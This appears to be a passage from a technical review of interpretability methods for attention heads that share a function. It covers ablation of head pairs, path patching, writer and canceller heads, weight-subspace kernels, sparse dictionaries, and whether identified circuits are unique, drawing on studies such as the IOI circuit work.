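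A variant of the method separates heads that serve different parts of a task by fitting gates that preserve one version of the task and destroy another. In one test, Nam and colleagues fitted gates on five tasks to keep the ability to learn from examples and remove the ability to follow written instructions. On a sixth task, forming plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Reversing the aim separated the two abilities less well, as accuracy fell to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions.

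### Pairs of heads in a study of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, removed pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B-it to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They instructed the model to play a warm character who avoids friction, set head outputs to zero, and measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the KL divergence. They call a pair redundant if the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects, and synergistic if it is larger:

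| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | Synergistic |

These labels are reversed for a removal test, because removing two heads that can substitute for each other has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Among these pairs, only heads 22.9 and 22.3 show that pattern.

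Removing head 22.11 alone gave a divergence of 0.011, and removing 22.10 as well reduced it to 0.004. The second removal partly reversed the effect of the first, so the two heads don't behave like substitutes. More likely, they push the output in different directions. Jain and colleagues report a similar result for a group of six heads, whose joint effect was 0.006 while their individual effects summed to 0.032. They attribute this to the heads compensating for each other when removed together, but a removed head cannot compensate for anything.

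Even the result for the last pair, heads 22.9 and 22.3, is uncertain because of the choice of measure. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so if two equally strong heads push the output in the same direction and their effects simply add up, their joint divergence is about twice the sum of their single divergences. For this pair it was about 1.7 times the sum, so the effects may just be additive. Signed changes in individual logits would be a better test of this than KL divergence.

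### Choosing a test

| Suspected arrangement | Suitable test | Expected result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that add up | Joint and single removals, measured in logits | The joint loss equals the sum | Opposite interactions cancel in large groups |
| Two heads in a layer that each suffice | Removal of all pairs | The joint loss exceeds the sum | A third substitute hides the effect |
| Three or more heads that each suffice | Restoration of single heads, then removal of the whole group | Each head restores the behaviour alone | Greedy selection keeps only one |
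| A main head with backups in later layers | Conditional co-ablation | The backups' effects grow | The primary set is wrong or too small |
| Alternative sets spread over many layers | Causal head gating, repeated many times | Heads are facilitating in some fits and irrelevant in others | The fitting procedure adds variation of its own |
| Heads that need each other | Removal of all pairs | The joint loss is smaller than the sum | Heads that oppose each other can look similar |

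## Separating heads by what they read and where they write

Heads with equal effects on the logit difference can still do different jobs. Suppose heads A and B are in the same layer and head C is in a later one. A writes 1 straight to the output, while B writes 1 into the input of C, which copies it to the output. Removing A or B alone costs 1 and removing both costs 2, so they look like two additive heads with the same function. The difference appears when one replaces only part of what each head sends:

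| Signal replaced | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole head output | 1 | 1 |
| Only what goes straight to the output | 1 | 0 |
| Only what head C reads | 0 | 1 |

### Path patching

The tests in the last two rows are examples of path patching. Wang and colleagues introduced the method for the IOI circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes through a network. One chooses a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream. The procedure of Wang and colleagues is then:

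1. Run the behaviour prompt and the counterfactual prompt, and record every head's output.
2. Run the behaviour prompt again with the sender's output from the counterfactual prompt. Hold all other heads at their recorded behaviour outputs, but let MLPs and normalisation compute as usual.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the behaviour prompt once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after it compute as usual.
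5. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact run.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops them from passing on the change or reacting to it, so backup heads cannot hide the sender's contribution when the receiver is the final residual stream. If the receiver is another head, later heads can still compensate in step 4.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the general case by giving each route its own copy of the input. In a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their result to the residual stream, the output is

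$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input appears four times, once for each route, so one can write

$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

Setting only $x_3$ to the counterfactual prompt changes only the signal that passes through both layers. Pearl calls the resulting change a path-specific effect. Changing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together replaces everything that passes through $f_1$, which gives the natural indirect effect of that layer.

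In the IOI circuit, path patching sorts the heads by receiver:

| Receiver | Heads whose signal matters |
|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in favour of the answer, 10.7 and 11.10 against it |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 |

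Path patching separates the heads that write the answer from those that direct the name movers' attention. It can also separate heads within a layer. For example, heads 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9 all count as induction heads, but 5.5 mainly affects what the S-inhibition heads copy, while 5.8 and 5.9 affect where they attend. The induction label also fits 5.8 and 5.9 less well; head 5.8, for instance, gives less than a tenth of its attention to the token after the first "John". Path patching does not separate 9.6 from 9.9, because both write the name directly to the logits.

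Path patching can miss senders that substitute for each other, just as removing whole heads one at a time can, so one still has to test senders in groups. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical voters who decide by majority. With five voters, the routes from any three fully explain the outcome, even though all five voted.

### Using several pairs of prompts

Path patching shows where a signal goes. To find out what the signal contains, one can change one property of the prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues did this for the four S-inhibition heads, which could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its position. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from prompts in which the name, the position or both pointed elsewhere. The logit difference was then:

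| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position signal makes the model score the wrong name above the correct one. Wang and colleagues approximate the six values by $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals, so the position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal.

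In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a further set of contrasts and found that the position signal depends largely on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". This is simpler than the expected encoding, the distance between the name's two occurrences. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". When the replacement came from prompts with different names and extra text before and between them, 93% of the logit difference remained, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

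In these experiments the researchers replaced whole groups of heads or layers. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, used two contrasts to sort individual heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. The model sees an image with two objects and a caption that describes object A and breaks off before object B. To complete it, the model could first work out the position of the object still missing from the caption and then look up the features at that position. Assouel and colleagues took head outputs at the last token from a run on a second image and inserted them into the original run:

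| Second image | Inserting a head that computes the position | Inserting a head that retrieves the features |
|---|---|---|
| A and B trade places | The model looks at A and gives A's colour | No change, since the target is still B |
| A new object C replaces B | No change, since the position is the same | The model gives C's colour |

Each head's score was the shift in logits from the original answer to the predicted one, averaged over 50 samples. The heads that responded to the first contrast, which Assouel and colleagues call position-ID heads, were mostly in layers 18–21. Those that responded to the second, which they call feature-retrieval heads, were mostly in layers 21–27.

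The attention patterns fit this division. The strongest position-ID heads attended mainly to the description of the previous object in the caption, while the strongest feature-retrieval heads attended to the part of the image that showed the target. Assouel and colleagues also swapped the average position information in two objects' key vectors. In layers 21–28, this swap made the model report the other object's colour with 93–99% efficacy.

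With either contrast alone, half of these heads would have looked irrelevant. But the method separates heads only by function, so it can't distinguish two feature-retrieval heads in one layer, which would both respond to object C. A single head could also respond to both contrasts.

### Writers and cancellers

Heads that respond to the same contrast can push the answer in opposite directions. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A function vector is a combination of head outputs that can make a model perform a task when it is added while the model processes a prompt without examples. Wang did not select heads by the standard procedure for function vectors, so it is unclear how far the results apply to heads selected that way.

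Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7", and a fifth pair for the model to label. There were two families of rules, one based on comparing numbers and one on divisibility. Wang measured the logit difference between the right and the wrong label in three stages:

1. Shortlist heads whose direct contribution depends on the labels in the examples, together with the heads that have the largest direct contributions overall.
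2. Make prompt pairs with the same question but different rules. Restore each head's signal along its direct path and express the effect as a share of the change between the two prompts.
3. Call a head a writer if its share is significant and at least 5%, and a canceller if it is significant and −5% or lower. Then remove each group on 500 new prompts.

Across the six combinations of model and rule family, this gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified for both families. Setting the groups' outputs to zero changed the logit difference as follows:

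| Model and rules | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1B, comparison | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| 1.4B, comparison | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| 410M, divisibility | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| 1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| 1.4B, divisibility | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

In the first row, someone who removed all 14 heads together would conclude that they play no part in the task. The exact cancellation depends on the replacement value, since the joint effect was −0.17 when the heads' outputs were replaced with their means. The opposite signs of the two groups are more robust, appearing in all six cases with both replacement values.

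Averaging within a layer is just as misleading. In layer 11 of the 410M model, four heads are classified for the comparison rules. Heads 11.1, 11.2 and 11.14 have effects of +11%, +26% and +11%, and head 11.4 has an effect of −22%. Their average of about 7% would make all four look like weak writers. Ranking heads by absolute effect doesn't help either. When Wang did this, the top 20 for each model contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers for the comparison rules. For the divisibility rules, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

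The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the intact models were right only 55–61% of the time when choosing between two labels. With the divisibility rules, replacing the writers' outputs with their means also raised accuracy, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, although it lowered the average logit difference.

The two groups also differ in what they read. Writers gave 34–52% of their attention to the labels in the examples. Cancellers gave 9–17 percentage points less to the labels and more to the punctuation between items.

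The sign of a head's effect depends on the task as well as the head. The 410M model's cancellers for the comparison rules supported the right answer when the task was to give the opposite of a word, and removing them lowered that answer's logit by 1.56.

### Comparing weights

All these tests depend on the chosen prompts. One can also compare the heads' weights, which need no prompts at all. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of it through each of its query, key, value and output matrices. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much two such subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

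$$PK = \lVert U^{\top} U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, and $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces. The kernel is 0 if every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to the other, and 64 if the subspaces are identical. If they share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. For two random subspaces of this size, its expected value is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

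One method is to compare what an earlier head writes with what a later head reads. This comparison found some of the connections in the IOI circuit, such as those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. It missed others, including those from the duplicate token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

To look for heads that share a function, one compares the same kind of matrix in each, such as the output matrix. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small this way and checked whether pairs from the same class came first. The kernel scored 0.047 out of 1 on a measure that penalises false matches near the top of the ranking, compared with 0.013 for an older weight-based score from Elhage and colleagues. Few pairs belong to the same class (15 of the 10,296 are pairs of induction heads), so even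 a useful ranking scores low. Still, the kernel is far too inaccurate to assign functions by itself.

There are several reasons why similar weights do not prove a shared function:

- The kernel ignores signs. Multiplying a head's output matrix by −1 turns a writer into a canceller but leaves the subspace the same.
- Two heads can write to the same subspace and attend to different tokens.
- In models where heads share key and value matrices, the key and value subspaces of all heads in a group are identical whatever the heads do.

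The overlap can also depend on how training divided the work. Suppose two heads have the same attention pattern, and write $V_1$, $V_2$ for their value matrices and $O_1$, $O_2$ for their output matrices. As in the earlier re-splitting argument, the layer computes the same function if one changes the matrices to

$$V_1 - cV_2, \quad V_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad O_1, \quad O_2 + cO_1$$

If the rows of $O_1$ and $O_2$ are all perpendicular to one another and of equal length, the kernel between the two output subspaces is 0 before the change and $64c^2/(1+c^2)$ after it. With $c = 3$, the kernel after the change is 57.6, so the same layer function is compatible with both no overlap and almost complete overlap.

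### Attention-head superposition

A head may also be the wrong unit to look for. Attention-head superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more functions than it has heads, so that one function is spread over several heads and one head serves several functions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that the researchers who proposed the idea first thought they had found a toy example and later decided that it did not quite qualify. Clearer examples have followed. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained small attention models to solve several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task got its own pair, one positive and one negative. With three heads for two tasks, the heads had these signs:

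| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | Negative | Negative |
| Head 2 | Positive | Positive |
| Head 3 | Negative | Positive |

All three heads contribute to both tasks, so no head belongs to one task alone.

There is good evidence that single heads in language models serve several functions. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten learned features most strongly associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. The estimate relies on human judgement, but they confirmed one case by ablation. Removing head 10.2 damaged both digit copying and the completion of web addresses more than removing any other head in layer 10. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar case in a two-layer model, where an induction head also raised the probability of earlier words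 whether or not the text before them matched the current text.

### Sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to find smaller units. Kissane and colleagues place the results of all heads in a layer, before the output matrix, next to each other in one long vector $z$. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates this vector as

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i$$

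where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are learned directions called features, and the strengths $f_i$ are zero or positive. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any given token. Each direction has one slice per head, and Kissane and colleagues use the relative length of a slice to estimate how much that head contributes to the feature.

This helped them separate two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small that had seemed redundant. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it responds when at least two preceding tokens match an earlier passage, while head 5.5 responds when only one does. They confirmed this without the autoencoder by taking natural text with a longer match and changing a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. This may be why the IOI circuit contains 5.5 but not 5.1, since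 the repeated name in that task is a single-token match.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce its output. In this method, called Lorsa, only a few small heads are active at each token, and each can write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, they used about 6,000 small heads per layer and allowed 64 to be active at once. About 25% of the small heads were spread over several original heads. One, which predicts "you" when "you" followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, was divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.

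Lorsa suits heads that share a function because its training target is the layer's output, which stays the same however the original heads divide the work. A unit can therefore describe what heads 5.0 and 5.7 do together without first deciding how much each contributes. The features of Kissane and colleagues depend more on the split, because they describe the heads' results before the output matrix. Their slice lengths even depend on a head's internal scale. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged, but a feature that two heads shared equally would then seem to come 67% from that head.

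Dictionaries also have a uniqueness problem of their own. Suppose a layer writes one vector for colour and one for shape, and the data contain red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles in equal numbers. Two dictionaries with four features each reproduce the layer perfectly:

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per input |
|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1 |

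Training for sparsity favours the second dictionary even if the model computes colour and shape separately. Dictionary size, the strength of the sparsity requirement and the training text all affect which features appear. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the autoencoder's assumptions and on how well it was trained.

The dictionaries are also incomplete. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved between 76% and 99% of that layer's benefit to prediction across layers, so the dictionary may miss part of a behaviour. In Lorsa, groups of small heads share their query and key matrices, so it is uncertain whether one can interpret them separately. Most of the small heads are also never active. The method treats each layer separately, so it cannot detect a function that several layers share.

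Singular value decomposition can split up a single head's weights without training a dictionary. It breaks the weight matrix into directions ordered by strength, which are unique up to sign if their strengths differ. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that, in small models, each direction corresponds to one pair of features as long as the head has enough dimensions. When there are more pairs than dimensions, the most important pairs keep their own directions, but the rest mostly share the weakest one, so the decomposition can't separate them.

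## Checking the result and how far it is unique

The next step is to check whether the candidate set of heads from the earlier tests accounts for the behaviour, and whether another set would account for it equally well. A candidate set can pass the most common check and still omit half of the heads that share a function.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without the heads in $K$. For any set of heads, let $F$ be the average logit difference when those heads run normally and all the others are mean-ablated.

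- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike when they lose the same heads.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head therefore matters at least in some situation.

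Faithfulness is the case of completeness where $K$ is empty. Chen and colleagues use "completeness" to mean the damage from removing the circuit, which corresponds to the case where $K$ is the whole circuit.

In an example layer, either head A or head B is enough for the behaviour, and a third head, N, does nothing. The readout is $\min(1, A + B)$.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality score of the weakest head |
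|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only head A is faithful, because A produces the full output. It is also minimal, because the output falls to 0 without A. But it is incomplete, because removing A leaves no heads in the circuit, while the model still has B. The circuit with both heads passes all three tests. It counts as minimal even though one head would be enough, because each head matters once the other is removed.

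In the IOI task, the logit difference of the 26-head circuit differs from the model's 3.56 by 0.46. Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few others. The simpler circuit is off by only 0.1, so it would look better if faithfulness were the only test. This is probably because it omits both heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it, and these omissions partly cancel. Removing whole classes of heads shows the difference between the circuits. For example, when the name movers are removed, the model still has its backup name movers, which the simpler circuit lacks.

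A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample. Their circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the worst case found subsets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. The published circuit is not complete by the paper's own standard, and the worst cases for the simpler circuit were about as bad. On minimality, removing any component changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$, although for some heads the change was not much larger.

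The full test is much easier within one layer. If a candidate consists of four heads and all other layers stay intact, it has only 16 subsets to remove. Testing every subset in both the circuit and the model takes 32 runs per prompt.

### Random heads of the same number and depth

The effect of removing the selected heads means little without a comparison to the effect of removing random sets of heads. Each random set should contain the same number of heads from the same layers as the selected set, because a head in an early layer can influence more of the later computation than one near the output.

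Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, gives an example where the random heads mattered more than the chosen ones. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with 18 layers of 18 heads. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention patterns recover known pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. He then set heads to zero and measured how well the model's attention predicts which genes respond when experimenters suppress a given gene:

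| Heads removed | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

None of the drops for the top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the small drop for the random heads was. The heads were ranked by how closely their attention resembled known biology, not by their measured effect on the output. This result is a reason not to choose heads by what their attention looks like.

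Kendiukhov interprets the flat scores as a sign that the function is spread redundantly across the network. Depth could also explain them. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score he computes from the attention in layer 13. If the removal experiments also used that layer, heads in later layers could not affect the score. Removing all 18 heads of layer 14 did leave it exactly unchanged. The attention patterns that resemble gene regulation are concentrated in late layers, whereas the random heads come from the whole network, so removing the random set may have done more harm because more of its heads were early enough to matter. Testing random sets matched for depth would show whether this explains the difference.

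Removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. These heads therefore affect the model's predictions, though they hardly affect this measure.

### Retrained models

Retraining the same architecture from different random seeds shows whether a result is specific to one network or comes from the task. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a small transformer, with four attention layers of four heads each, that decides whether a jet (a narrow spray of particles) came from a top quark. Rai and Ganguly trained it with five random seeds and measured the drop in logits from setting each head to zero. The drop was 1.49 ± 0.05 for head 0.1 and 1.47 ± 0.05 for head 1.3. The same six heads caused the largest drops in all five models, though their order varied.

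This stability is surprising. Nothing distinguishes the four heads in the first layer before training, so a function that forms in head 1 with one seed should be equally likely to form in head 0, 2 or 3 with another. The chance that the layer's strongest head has the same number in all five models is $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. The reported spread is also nearly the same for the strongest heads as for heads with almost no effect. The agreement would be easier to explain if the five models shared their initial weights, or if someone had matched the heads by function before comparing them. Anyone who repeats this check should match heads by function, because head numbers are arbitrary.

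In the model Rai and Ganguly studied, keeping only the six leading heads active gave a ROC-AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the whole network. They also tested 200 random sets of six heads, which averaged 0.869. Eight of these sets (4%) did at least as well as the chosen circuit. If that rate holds across all 8,008 ways to choose six heads out of 16, about 320 sets perform this well, so the circuit is better than most but far from unique.

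Rai and Ganguly also tested pairs and call heads 0.1 and 0.2 strongly redundant, because removing both causes a loss of 0.73 logits, while the losses from removing each alone add up to 2.24. The label is reversed, as in the study of sycophancy, because removing 0.2 as well restores about half of the 1.49 logits lost by removing 0.1 alone. The two heads write in nearly the same direction on average, and later layers may depend on the balance between them.

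### New prompts and other replacement values

Choosing the strongest head and measuring it on the same prompts exaggerates its effect. Suppose a layer has 32 heads with no effect, and random variation between prompts gives each score a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The highest of the 32 scores will still be about 0.2 logits on average. Selecting heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another, preferably with different templates, avoids this bias. When prompts are resampled to calculate intervals, repeating the selection each time also shows whether the same heads still rank highest.

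A harder test is to predict from the circuit where the model will fail. The IOI circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, making both names appear twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts where the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about John, who already appeared twice, did not hurt performance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

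Testing a second replacement value can overturn a result that has passed every other check. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this for MLP neurons, not attention heads. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B with the largest effects on ten questions, such as whether a country's capital is Paris or Stockholm. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the lead by 24%.

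Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the lead changed by at most 1%. The activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.5. Zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the model relies on, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular capital. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt would give the same pair of results. The resampling result is therefore the relevant one for a claim that heads carry the information that distinguishes two prompts.

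### Every circuit in a small network

These controls can show that a circuit works, but not that it is the only one that does. Counting the circuits that would pass requires testing them all, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* does for networks with a handful of neurons and no attention heads. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The paper tests every possible part of this network on its own and finds 85 circuits that make no errors. Each of these has, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

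As the size of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The paper counted each interpretation of each circuit separately, but included only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less unused capacity, but the decline stopped at about four functions.

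Not all of these circuits are real alternatives. If one neuron performed the whole computation and five others did nothing, a circuit could include any subset of the five and still be perfect, giving 32 perfect circuits with the same mechanism. A circuit with zero error gives the right answers but may not produce the same raw output as the network. Keeping only the smallest circuits would remove many of the duplicates, but the paper reports that sparsity did not single out one explanation in its experiments.

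### 75 circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models, where nobody can list every circuit. In their task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and should then repeat the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they took three separate samples of words and ran the automated search ACDC on each sample in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

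The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. Repeated searches within one frequency band also gave different circuits. But a circuit found with words from one band also worked on words from the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from one band could also replace those from another. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds different members of a family of circuits that do the same thing.

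To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. In the copying task, the comparison could miss accuracy advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

Given the 99% figure, most of the connections that differed between circuits were probably optional extras. If the search had chosen freely between equally good substitutes, each would have appeared in only some of the circuits, so many would have dropped out of the shared core and the core would have performed badly. Some heads in the core may still have equally good substitutes, because ACDC normally tests components in a fixed order and would tend to keep the same one of two equal heads every time.

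Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This can hide how much the circuit is missing. A circuit defined as a list of heads keeps all of their connections, so it can look more faithful than one that specifies the individual connections between components.

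### Why another study found circuits that are not interchangeable

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a different conclusion for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would document the same circuit. He varied the search objective, ablation method, counterfactual prompts, output measure, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a circuit that met the threshold.

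Half of the pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their combined connections. About 48% of the analyses placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and 44% placed it mainly in the late layers. With circuit size held fixed, two analyses still disagreed about the layers in 27% of cases, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size.

To compare function, Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement one would expect by chance:

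$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The score was 0.015, from which Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Much of the conflict with Makou and colleagues comes from the circuits being compared. Their study varied the words and kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale varied the method. A third of Mahale's circuits contain only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits of that size were right on about 51% of prompts, where guessing between two names would give 50%, and circuits that perform at chance cannot agree more than chance allows. In the larger models, by contrast, the ACDC circuits for the copying task kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy.

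The selection rule may have favoured weak circuits. About 52% of Mahale's pool passed on comprehensiveness, which normally means the damage from removing a circuit. With an AND readout, which needs every head, a single head would pass even though it cannot produce the behaviour alone.

Weak circuits do not fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes with accuracy up to 95%. Kappa is hard to interpret near 95% accuracy, because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts agree on 90.5% by chance, so the statistic depends on a few errors. The circuits of intermediate size are better evidence for Mahale's conclusion, since they perform above chance and still succeed on largely different prompts.

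Together, the two studies support treating circuits as interchangeable when they come from the same search method and perform nearly as well as the model, at least for simple copying. They give no reason to assume this for circuits from different methods. Comparing only accurate circuits, and using their logit differences on each prompt instead of right and wrong answers, would separate the explanations better. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task.

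### Every subset of 12 neurons

In a second experiment, again on neurons, Yavuz tested how much of a reported group is necessary. The questions took two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

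He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it.

Two separate sets can each change the answer without being substitutes in the sense of an OR gate. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5 logits and the effects add up. If the lead is 2, any five neurons change the answer, so there are two separate groups of five that each do so. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. The neurons behave the same way in both cases, but only in the second case does a group seem to have no alternative.

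The results fit this explanation fairly well. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits and in only 4 of 13 where it was higher, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data. Only about 1% of neuron pairs interacted by more than his threshold. Larger subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their parts, so there was probably some saturation as well. Yavuz recommends reporting the original lead along with the sizes of all sufficient subsets. His results cover only the 12 neurons he selected, so other neurons in the model might also change the answer.

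### Selecting one circuit or reporting them all

One response to finding several equally good circuits is to make the criteria stricter until only one remains. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help with heads A and B, which give two circuits of the same size. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more component, and suggests requiring a causal justification for everything a circuit leaves out.

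Completeness and minimality together do not guarantee a unique result either. Suppose head A writes 1, head B writes 1, head C writes −1, and the readout sums the three outputs. A circuit with only A is complete, because B and C cancel each other out regardless of what happens to A. The circuit with all three heads is also complete, and both circuits are minimal.

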